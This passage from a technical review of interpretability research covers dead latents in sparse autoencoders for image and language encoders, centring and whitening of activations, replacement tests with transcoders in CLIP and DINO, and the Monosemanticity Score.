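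Latents with negative scores on every token became active again only as the bias moved towards the mean, which removed the negative shift. With the bias frozen, they stayed dead.

The fast recovery also causes new deaths, because the decline that opens places in the top $k$ pushes some active latents below zero on every token. At $\gamma = 14$, TopK deaths fell by 52 points during this phase while ReLU deaths rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, TopK deaths fell by 32 points and ReLU deaths rose by 31, so the total hardly changed.

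The bias is slow for two reasons. The first is that a small change in the encoder weights has a larger effect than an equally small change in the bias. For $z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b)$,

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_i} = x - b, \qquad \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial b} = -w_i$$

The left-hand side is about as long as the mean when the bias starts at zero, whereas $w_i$ has length one. The latents can therefore learn to reproduce a large offset with small changes to their weights, but the bias itself has to move the whole distance to the mean. The second reason is that once the latents reproduce the mean, the remaining error moves the bias very little. When Simon and colleagues froze the latents, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87% after a million steps.

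Recovery time thus depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on $\gamma$. In two protein models, ESM3 and AlphaFold3, one layer each had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of its latents dead. The mean was about 500 units long for ESM3 and about 80,000 for AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of the latents were still dead for ESM3 and 98% for AlphaFold3.

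### Why auxiliary losses fail when the offset is large

In the version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues tested, the scores of dead latents pass through a ReLU first, so latents with negative scores still get no gradient. AuxK helped by keeping the scores of latents that TopK had not selected from falling below zero, not by making the bias move faster. This prevented most new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. At 30 and above, most latents that were dead by ReLU had been dead from the start, and AuxK made little difference.

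Ghost gradients scale a latent's training signal by the exponential of its score, which is about 0.00005 at a score of −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did not fix deaths caused by an offset, but they did not test the explanation.

The success of AuxK on language models may therefore be a poor guide to image encoders. With Gao and colleagues' full recipe, only 7% of 16 million latents died on GPT-4. Based on tests with GPT-2 Small, they credit this mainly to AuxK and to initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder. But they also initialized the bias to a typical activation, which removes most of any offset. Simon and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ below 1 for GPT-2, so tests on that model could reveal little about how much the bias initialization matters for other models.

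### Removing the offset

If the bias starts at the mean, the shift disappears and the score becomes

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

This mean-centring requires no extra computation when the dictionary is used. It also tests the theory more directly than the correlations, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the rest of training unchanged.

On the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, ordinary training left about 75% of latents dead, compared with about 25% with AuxK. With mean-centring, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout. A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

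Centring also worked in image models with a different activation rule. For the large DINOv2 model, it reduced the share of dead latents in a JumpReLU dictionary from 62.8% to zero while keeping the intended sparsity of about 64 active latents. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share fell from 67.7% to zero.

How the researcher computes the "typical activation" can decide whether centring works at all. The arithmetic mean is sensitive to a few tokens with extreme activations. If 99 numbers equal 1 and the hundredth equals 1,000, their mean is about 11 but their median is 1. The geometric median extends the median to vectors. It is the point $m$ that minimises

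$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - m \rVert_2$$

In 15 of the 19 networks, the mean and the geometric median gave nearly the same centre. In the other four, extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, and in three of these they also changed its direction. The table gives the percentage of dead latents in untrained TopK dictionaries for these four networks. Simon and colleagues chose the layer with the largest difference in each network, so these are the worst cases.

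| Network and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

Subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than doing nothing in three of the four models. It moved most activations away from zero, which created a new offset. The problem isn't unique to images, since it also occurred in ModernBERT, a language model, but both DINOv3 models had it and many vision transformers have high-norm tokens.

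### When the activations vary in too few directions

Centring reduced the share of dead latents at layer 1 of DINOv3-7B from 74.6% to 23.5%. The remaining latents are dead because nearly all the variance lies along a few directions. Latents that line up with those directions have the largest scores on almost every token, so TopK rarely selects the others, even though none of them has a negative shift.

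Simon and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component and $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$ is its share of the total, the effective rank is

$$\exp\!\Big( -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j \Big)$$

Variance spread equally over 100 directions gives an effective rank of 100. At layer 1 of DINOv3-7B, the effective rank is 0.12% of the width, or about five directions out of 4,096.

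PCA whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. Whitening eliminated the remaining dead latents at initialisation in every network. The next table gives the percentage of dead latents for the five vision models and two language models, at the layer with the most after centring.

| Network and layer | Effective rank (% of width) | No centring | Centred | Whitened |
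|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 74.6 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30 | 55.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-B, layer 1 | 2.85 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 1 | 5.43 | 54.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT, layer 5 | 37.63 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After whitening, a direction with a thousandth of the variance of another counts equally in the reconstruction loss, so the dictionary may use latents for detail that hardly matters to the network. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the width. Their own results suggest that this limit is too high, since centring alone was enough for DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion. The CLIP ViT-L/14 suite instead gives each original dimension the same variance, a weaker step that ignores correlations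 between dimensions. In the genome model Evo1, 73% of latents were dead after centring. This weaker step reduced the share to 49%, whereas whitening reduced it to zero.

### Do the revived latents mean anything?

Lower death rates are mainly useful if the additional live latents respond to something recognisable. On DINOv3, almost no latents in the uncentred dictionary had a meaningful Monosemanticity Score, whereas with centring most of the 8,192 latents scored above zero.

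A latent that never activates scores zero, so much of this gain comes from having more live latents. The comparison doesn't show that the average live latent becomes purer. Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true directions are known. At $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

### Limits of the vision results

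All the vision activations came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes. If the researchers enlarged them to the usual 224 pixels, a 14-pixel patch in DINOv2 would cover only two by two original pixels. Such patches contain little detail and resemble one another, which could reduce $\sigma$, and therefore raise $\gamma$, and could also make the effective rank too low. The death rates for DINO may therefore be higher than they would be on ImageNet. Simon and colleagues did not test CLIP, the encoder behind most of the dictionaries discussed so far.

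The high death rate on some image encoders is therefore weak evidence that images are harder to decompose. Most of it disappears when the bias is initialized well, and some of the rest may reflect the choice of images. The death rate does show that researchers can't assume training settings from language models will work on image encoders.

### Deaths that begin during training

Removing the offset doesn't stop latents from dying when the training settings are unsuitable. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU dictionaries on Stable Diffusion with different L1 coefficients. No latents were dead at the start, but with a coefficient of 0.1 about 80% died during training. Ghost gradients somewhat reduced this kind of death on some networks, but centring did not.

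A high learning rate can also kill latents, because one large update may push a latent's scores below zero on every token. The published results are unclear about how much centring protects against this. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone drove the death rate above 90% on artificial data, regardless of centring. But their summary of the same experiment gives death rates below 6% for centred dictionaries at every learning rate tested.

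### Overlapping directions as another explanation

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) attribute dead latents to overlapping directions in the dictionary. When many directions overlap, several combinations can reconstruct an activation about equally well. Under an L1 penalty, a tiny change in the activation can then switch the best code from one combination to another. An encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can't reproduce these jumps. Some latents end up with negative scores on every input, so they receive no gradient and die. Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation.

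They describe the sensitivity of the best code with a quantity that scales as

$$H_A \sim \frac{\lVert D_{A^c}^\top D_A \rVert_2}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)}$$

The columns of $D_A$ are the directions active in the code, and those of $D_{A^c}$ are the inactive ones. The numerator grows when active and inactive directions overlap. The denominator shrinks when active directions overlap with one another, from 1 for two perpendicular directions to 0.1 for two with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

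Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE, replaces the usual sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on each latent's recent activity, and the second term makes the best code change more smoothly. The table compares this design with TopK dictionaries trained without AuxK or other revival methods.

| Data | L0 | TopK: dead | TopK: explained variance | Elastic net: dead | Elastic net: explained variance |
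|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, heavy overlap | about 16 | 97.7% | 47.0% | 40.9% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 68.0% | 6.6% | 63.2% |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 76.0% | 1.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 64 | 80.2% | 58.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |

The elastic net usually keeps more latents alive, but it reconstructs less well on language models, and much less well on Llama. It is also uncertain why more latents stay alive. Chaudhry and colleagues credit stronger penalties on very active latents, but their formula for $w_i$ gives those latents a weaker L1 penalty, and only the squared term penalises them more.

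Their artificial test doesn't separate overlap from an offset. They create overlap by adding a common component $v$ to every true direction:

$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\; v$$

In the test with heavy overlap, $\rho$ is 0.9 and each sample combines 16 of 1,024 directions. If all 16 have a value of 1, each sample contains about $16\sqrt{0.9} = 15.2$ units of $v$, while the part that differs between samples has a length of about $\sqrt{16 \times 0.1} = 1.3$, so $\gamma$ is about 12. For 1,024 latents and $k = 16$, the TopK formula then predicts that 96% of latents are dead at the start, close to the 97.7% that Chaudhry and colleagues found after training. More variable positive values would lower $\gamma$, but a sizeable offset would remain. The offset alone could therefore explain most of the deaths in this test. Repeating the test with centred data would show how many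 deaths are due to overlap.

The Llama result qualifies the finding that dictionaries for language models need not have dead latents. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on small language models. The Llama dictionary has 131,072, so its average latent is active on one token in 2,048 when $k = 64$, and many latents may get too little training. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that limited data explains some of the remaining deaths. They did not test image encoders, so there is no direct evidence that too little training contributes to dead latents in dictionaries for those models.

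### Why Prisma's all-token dictionaries have few dead latents

Prisma's ReLU dictionaries for all CLIP tokens have almost no dead latents, even though CLIP is a vision transformer and the dictionaries are six times as wide as those of Simon and colleagues. Several explanations could reconcile this with the theory, but nobody has tested them on these dictionaries.

Unlike TopK, ReLU doesn't limit how many latents can be active at once. Even at $\gamma = 3$, the formula gives 8% dead latents under ReLU, compared with 94% under TopK for a dictionary as wide as Prisma's. Prisma may also have removed the offset by initializing the bias at the geometric median, as it did in at least one all-token ReLU dictionary for a different ViT. If it did the same for CLIP, few latents would have been dead at the start.

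The L1 penalties were mostly too weak to kill latents later in training. Joseph and colleagues also used ghost gradients, which can help with latents that die during training. A latent also survives if any kind of token activates it, and these dictionaries were trained on CLS tokens, ordinary patches and high-norm patches. The low number of dead latents is therefore compatible with a substantial offset in CLIP's activations, and a TopK dictionary without centring might have many more dead latents on the same data.

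### Does the theory fit the early CLS token?

The dictionaries trained only on CLS tokens, which have many dead latents in the early layers, are a harder case. The CLS token starts out identical for every image, so in the first layers it should have a large mean, little variation and therefore a high $\gamma$. As attention adds information about the image, $\gamma$ should fall and more latents should survive. The comparison that follows is an inference, because no published study appears to have measured $\gamma$ for CLIP's CLS token.

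The formula fits the TopK dictionaries fairly well from layer 1 onwards. With 49,152 latents and $k = 64$, $t_k$ is 3.01. About 95% of latents are dead at layers 1 to 3, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 3 in the formula. Only 1% are dead by layer 9, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ below 1. These values of $\gamma$ are plausible, but the formula describes untrained dictionaries and the counts come from trained ones.

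At layer 0, 47% of the TopK latents are alive, far more than at layers 1 to 4, which contradicts this account. The CLS token has had the least chance to gather image information at layer 0, so $\gamma$ should be highest there and the most latents should die.

The ReLU dictionaries don't fit either. An offset can kill at most half of the latents by ReLU before training, but at layers 0 to 3 more than 95% are dead. The other deaths must have happened during training. One possible cause is the way these dictionaries start. Joseph and colleagues copied the decoder's weights to the encoder, so about half of the 49,152 latents are active at first. Together they reconstruct roughly

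$$\frac{n}{2d} = \frac{49{,}152}{2 \times 768} = 32$$

times the vector they receive. Training has to reduce their output drastically. When all the tokens are nearly the same, every update pushes the same latents down, and many could end up below zero permanently. In an all-token dictionary, different tokens activate different latents, which makes this less likely.

If the bias started at the geometric median, the offset can't explain the TopK deaths, and low effective rank would be the more likely cause. The early CLS token may vary between images in only a few directions. One pass over CLIP's activations would give both $\gamma$ and the effective rank at every layer. Retraining the early CLS dictionaries with centring and then with whitening would show whether the offset or the low rank is responsible.

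## Replacement tests: running the model on the dictionary's output

A dictionary can explain most of the variance and have few dead latents but still lose the part of the activation that the network relies on. To check for this, researchers run an image through the network up to a chosen layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then measure how much worse the network performs. For a transcoder, they replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction.

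### Loss recovered

The usual score compares three cross-entropy losses. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched network, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss after "zero ablation", which sets the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

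A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. The score exceeds 100% if the reconstruction gives a lower loss than the original activations.

The percentage of loss recovered depends on how much the loss rises when the MLP's output is replaced with zeros. In the sweep over CLIP's MLP outputs by Joseph and colleagues, the most heavily penalised dictionary at layer 0 raises the loss from 3.41 to 3.50 and recovers 90.4%. The one at layer 1 raises the loss from 3.41 to 4.52, about 12 times as much, but recovers 91.4%. Its score is higher because zeroing the MLP's output raises the loss to 16.3 at layer 1 and only to 4.3 at layer 0. A rise of 1.1 divides the typical probability of the correct answer by three, so a dictionary can score above 90% and still make the model's predictions much worse.

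### SAEs that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues inserted the Prisma SAEs into CLIP and DINO one at a time. These are the percentages of loss recovered for the residual stream:

| Layer | CLIP, ReLU, all tokens | CLIP, ReLU, CLS | CLIP, TopK, CLS | DINO, ReLU, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
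| 3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.2 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.2 |
| 7 | 100.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.3 |
| 8 | 100.4 | 99.8 | 100.1 | 98.2 |
| 9 | 100.3 | 99.5 | 100.4 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100.8 | 99.1 | 101.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 98.0 | 84.2 | 103.0 | 99.5 |

In several layers of both networks, the loss falls when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This improvement grows with depth for the TopK dictionaries for the CLS token. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise. A dictionary learns patterns that recur across many images and tends to drop whatever it can't express with them. If the dropped part is mostly noise, the later layers receive a cleaner signal. Joseph and colleagues say the precise mechanism is unclear.

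The ReLU dictionaries for the same token show the opposite trend, and the loss rises noticeably at layer 11. The ReLU dictionary at that layer explains 65% of the variance, compared with 84% for TopK, so it probably discards useful information as well.

### A loss close to chance

The CLIP results depend on very small differences in loss. The untouched network has a loss of 6.762, and zero ablation raises it to 6.908, which is $\ln 1000$, the loss from giving all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. The untouched network therefore gives the correct class a typical probability of about 0.00116, compared with 0.001 under zero ablation, even though CLIP classifies images far better than chance.

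The likely reason is that the calculation turned CLIP's cosine similarities directly into probabilities. CLIP's own training first multiplies them by a learned factor of up to 100. Without that factor, the loss is roughly

$$L \approx \ln 1000 - (s_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the image's similarity to the correct label and $\bar{s}$ is its average similarity to all labels. Even an ideal classifier, with a similarity of 1 for the correct label and −1 for the others, would have a loss of 4.9. On this scale, the best TopK result, a fall of 0.0044 at layer 11, means that the correct label's average lead grew from about 0.146 to 0.150. Such a change can occur without altering the classification of a single image.

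For individual MLPs the range is narrower still. At the last MLP, the loss is 6.762 originally, 6.759 with the SAE and 6.768 after ablation, and the published score is 135.77%. The score depends on the SAE's improvement of 0.003 divided by the 0.006 increase from ablation, so rounding in the third decimal place alone would allow any score from about 129% to 180%. Because removing this MLP's output entirely raises the loss so little, the test can hardly distinguish a good reconstruction from a bad one.

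Dictionaries for only some of the tokens have another problem. The patch-only dictionary at layer 11 recovers 100%, but any reconstruction of the patches would score 100% there, because CLIP takes its output from the CLS token and the patches no longer affect it after the last layer. The ablation loss listed for this dictionary is 6.909, so the ablation must have zeroed the CLS token too, while the reconstruction replaced only the patches. Ablating only the tokens that the dictionary reconstructs would increase the loss less and could lower the scores of the patch-only and CLS-only dictionaries.

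DINO's results are easier to interpret because its loss is 1.885 originally and around 7 after ablation. The layer 7 dictionary gives the largest improvement, lowering the loss to 1.869 and raising the typical probability of the correct class by 1.6%. The layer 2 dictionary recovers 97.7% of the gap between the ablated and original loss, but the loss is still 0.12 above the original, which lowers that probability by 11%. The published tables have no error bars, so the small improvements might not recur on other images.

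Classification accuracy is a stricter test of the denoising explanation. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that replacing CLIP's final CLS token with its SAE reconstruction usually lowers accuracy. Multiplying the strongest latents by 1.5 before reconstructing sometimes raised accuracy, including gains on CIFAR-100 of 1.6 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.9 points for ViT-B/16. However, this scaling deliberately changes the activation, so the output is not a faithful reconstruction.

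In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), reconstructions from only 10 or 50 latents beat the original CLIP on satellite images and textures. The researchers chose the latents for each class by how often they were active on training images from the same dataset. This extra information about the task may explain the gain, so neither result is good evidence that reconstruction alone removes noise.

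### Prisma's transcoders for CLIP

Joseph and colleagues also replaced single MLPs with TopK transcoders, for layers 0 to 10. None of these lowered the loss.

| Layer | $k$ | Explained variance (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 96 | 94.7 |
| 1 | 256 | 94 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 93 | 83.9 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 90 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 512 | 76 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 96.8 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 94 | 98.4 |
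| 7 | 1,024 | 97 | 97.7 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 98 | 97.7 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 98 | 96.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 97 | 94.0 |

The transcoder for layer 4 explains much less variance than the one for layer 2 but recovers more of the loss. This is partly because the losses span a narrow range, with ablation of the layer 2 MLP raising the loss by only 0.037. In eight of the eleven layers, $k$ also exceeds the 768 dimensions of the MLP's output, so the high explained variance there means little.

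### Replacing many layers of CLIP at once

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested whether a set of transcoders can replace all of a model's MLPs at once, which replacing one MLP at a time doesn't show. They replaced up to 12 MLPs together in ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 and measured accuracy.

Separate cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were trained on CIFAR-100, COCO and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset), with an expansion factor of 16, or 12,288 latents per layer. Three activation functions were compared, namely TopK with $k = 128$, JumpReLU, and Abs-TopK, which keeps the 128 scores largest in absolute value. Average explained variance was mostly between 89% and 95%, with a low of 85%. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the TopK version explained at least 96% of the variance at the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

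The paper and its supplement report neither L0 for JumpReLU nor the number of dead latents. The CLTs may use far fewer than 12,288 latents per layer, because the TopK versions had no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents and the CLT formulas contain no bias that could remove a shared offset. Without L0, the JumpReLU results can't be compared with the others at equal sparsity.

The next table shows zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32 after replacing all 12 MLPs with TopK models. The single-layer transcoders use the same TopK rule as the CLTs. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class name whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding.

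| Dataset | Original | CLS only, CLT | CLS only, transcoders | All tokens, CLT | All tokens, transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 61.40 | 51.12 | 53.89 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.22 | 39.12 | 39.54 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.46 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Accuracy hardly changes when the replacement covers only the CLS token, but it falls by 10.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet-100 when the replacement covers all tokens. The CLT does slightly worse than the ordinary transcoders, although it has about 850 million weights, compared with 230 million for the transcoders. The image encoder has about 86 million. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking is less certain than the large drop in accuracy.

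ViT-B/16 loses less accuracy, possibly because its smaller patches make each token simpler. With TopK CLTs for all tokens, its accuracy falls from 65.97% to 58.82% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.34% to 80.94% on ImageNet-100. JumpReLU CLTs explain the same share of variance on CIFAR-100 (93.7%) but keep accuracy at 62.45%, so CLTs with equal explained variance can differ in accuracy by more than three points.

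### How errors build up

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the CLTs on activations from the untouched network. In the replacement test, each layer instead receives activations that the reconstructions in earlier layers have already altered. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the altered vector and the original one at layer $\ell$. If we ignore attention,

$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \underbrace{(\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{(\hat{y}'_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell)}_{\text{effect of altered input}}$$

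Here $y_\ell$ is the MLP's true output, $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the prediction from the original activations, and $\hat{y}'_\ell$ is the prediction from the altered ones. The published explained variance measures only the new error. The last term can be large if a small change in the input causes TopK to select different latents. Attention also lets an error in one patch reach the other tokens.

Suppose each layer adds an error of length $\varepsilon$ in an unrelated direction and leaves earlier errors unchanged. After 12 layers the squared error is $12\varepsilon^2$. If each layer also lengthens the existing error by 20%, the total is about $178\varepsilon^2$. A modest amplification at each layer can therefore matter more than the errors that the training loss measures.

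Chatzoudis and colleagues varied the first layer to be replaced and always continued to the last. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/32 with TopK CLTs on all tokens:

| First replaced layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 54.8 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 |

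Replacing layers 7 to 11 does no damage, even though these include the layers that the CLT reconstructs worst on CIFAR-100. Nearly all the damage comes from extending the replacement to earlier layers. An early error can grow and spread through more layers, while an error in a patch token at a late layer has few layers left in which to affect the CLS token. A dictionary's score on one layer therefore poorly predicts how much damage it will do in a full replacement.

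Accuracy sometimes rises when the replacement covers only late layers. On CIFAR-100, applying the Abs-TopK replacement to patches from layer 8 onwards raises ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.65% to 63.53%. This is more persuasive evidence of denoising than Prisma's changes in loss, but the CLT was trained on CIFAR-100 images and may simply have adapted CLIP to that dataset. The same replacement gains 0.4 points on ImageNet-100 and loses 0.2 on COCO.

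### Why replacing only the CLS token is an easy test

A test that replaces only the CLS token's MLP outputs in ViT-B/32 leaves most of the network's image processing intact, because the 49 patches still pass through the original MLPs and attention still brings their information into the CLS token at every layer.

Chatzoudis and colleagues offer a different explanation for the good results. They split each prediction into the contributions $c_{i \to j}$ that latents at layer $i$ make to layer $j$, and score each source layer by

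$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}$$

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for one target layer add up to 1. For patches, most of the credit goes to the target layer itself, but for the CLS token it is spread over many earlier layers. They suggest that this spread makes the CLS token less sensitive to an error in any one layer.

Their own comparison counts against this, because ordinary transcoders preserve accuracy almost as well in the CLS-only test even though they can't draw on earlier layers. Both kinds of transcoder preserve accuracy in this test because it leaves the patches intact.

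The CLS-only test also lacks a baseline. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report accuracy with the CLS token's MLP outputs zeroed, or set to their average over images, in every layer. If accuracy stayed high then too, a good CLS-only result would be weak evidence for the CLT. A smaller experiment suggests that at least the last MLP matters. When they replaced that MLP with the CLT's prediction and removed the highest-scoring source layer's contribution to the CLS token, ImageNet-100 accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%.

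Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many predictions change. Replacing the CLS token in all layers of ViT-B/32 changed 10.4% of CIFAR-100 predictions, but accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because corrections and new mistakes nearly balanced. Replacing the patches changed 35.2% of predictions when done in all layers and 2.5% when done only in the last two, so the CLT matches the original network closely in those two layers.

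### Newer transcoders with many more active latents

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a later study, reports a much smaller loss of accuracy from a full replacement. Replacing all 12 MLPs of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with ordinary transcoders lowered accuracy on icons for abstract concepts such as "angry" from 74.3% to 72.9%. The network gave the same answer as before for 90.2% of images. The final image embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.923 with the originals, compared with 0.968 for DINOv2.

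The CLIP transcoders explain 92% of the variance on average, only slightly more than the CLTs for ViT-B/32. The transcoders have four times as many latents per layer and allow 1,024 to be active, compared with 128. Icons are also simpler than photographs, so the higher $k$ may not be the only reason for the better result. Still, the two studies suggest that transcoders can replace CLIP's MLPs fairly well when many latents are active, though such a dense code does little to simplify the computation. Testing several values of $k$ on the same photographs would show how much accuracy is lost at each level of sparsity.

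Researchers have also used transcoders outside image encoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied transcoders to models that take images and produce text. In the FLUX.1 blocks that process text and image tokens separately, the transcoders had lower errors on text tokens. *DifFRACT* attributes this to the MLPs changing the text tokens less, so a low error can also mean that the transcoder had little computation to reproduce.

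### What this means for tracing computation

Circuit tracing uses the network with transcoders as a stand-in for the original. If their predictions differ, the traced path may explain a prediction the original never made. For ViT-B/32 with CLTs, this is a serious risk when the path runs through patch tokens in early layers, and the risk is lower for paths through the last few layers.

Language model researchers have the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a language model running entirely on CLT reconstructions predicts the same next token as the original on only about half of prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 65% agreement after replacing CLIP's patches, because the image classifier chooses among 100 classes and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

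Training a dictionary on reconstruction optimises it only indirectly for tracing. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, describe reconstruction error as a proxy for a separate measure called the replacement score. When they optimised that score directly, the results were unstable and noisy. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of a language model's own MLPs and trained a linear map to correct the output. This reconstructed the MLP output less accurately than transcoders did, but stayed closer to the original model's predictions. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders learn improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour. None of the replacement tests on CLIP includes this baseline, so CLIP's own neurons might do as well as the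 dictionaries.

A faithful replacement can still contain too many active latents for anyone to follow, so tracing also requires selecting a small circuit. In the icon study, the circuits contain an average of 162 latents per image, out of 589,824 across all layers. Adding noise to latents in the circuit sharply lowered the probability of the correct concept, while adding it to equally many latents outside had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the circuits matter. But keeping only the circuit and disrupting all other latents did not restore the prediction. Also restoring the most active 4% of the other latents brought the score for the correct concept back to 98% of its original value, while restoring 3% brought it to only 50%.

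They describe this as a small complement to the circuit, but if the 4% refers to all latents outside the circuit, it amounts to about 23,600 latents. Restoring the prediction would then take roughly four-fifths of the 29,500 or so latents active on a typical image. A random circuit of the same size did not recover even with all the other latents restored, which suggests that the 162 latents are necessary but far from sufficient.

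Transcoders also leave attention in place. Draye and colleagues note that tracing methods hold the attention patterns fixed while computing the links between latents. The resulting circuit can show what passes from one patch to another, but not why the network attended to the source patch.

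## Tests of whether a latent has one meaning

A dictionary can preserve a network's performance even if many of its latents respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often check for this by looking at the images that activate a latent most strongly, but they can't do that carefully for tens of thousands of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the Monosemanticity Score, which researchers can compute automatically for every latent.

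### The Monosemanticity Score

The score uses a separate image encoder to compare a latent's images. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Each pair of images counts in proportion to the product of the latent's activations on them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}, \qquad \tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

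Suppose a latent has activations of 10 and 8 on two photographs of parrots and 2 on a photograph of a ruler, and is inactive on all other images. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.008 |

The score is $0.668/1.16 = 0.58$. If the ruler activated the latent as strongly as the first parrot, the score would fall to 0.30.

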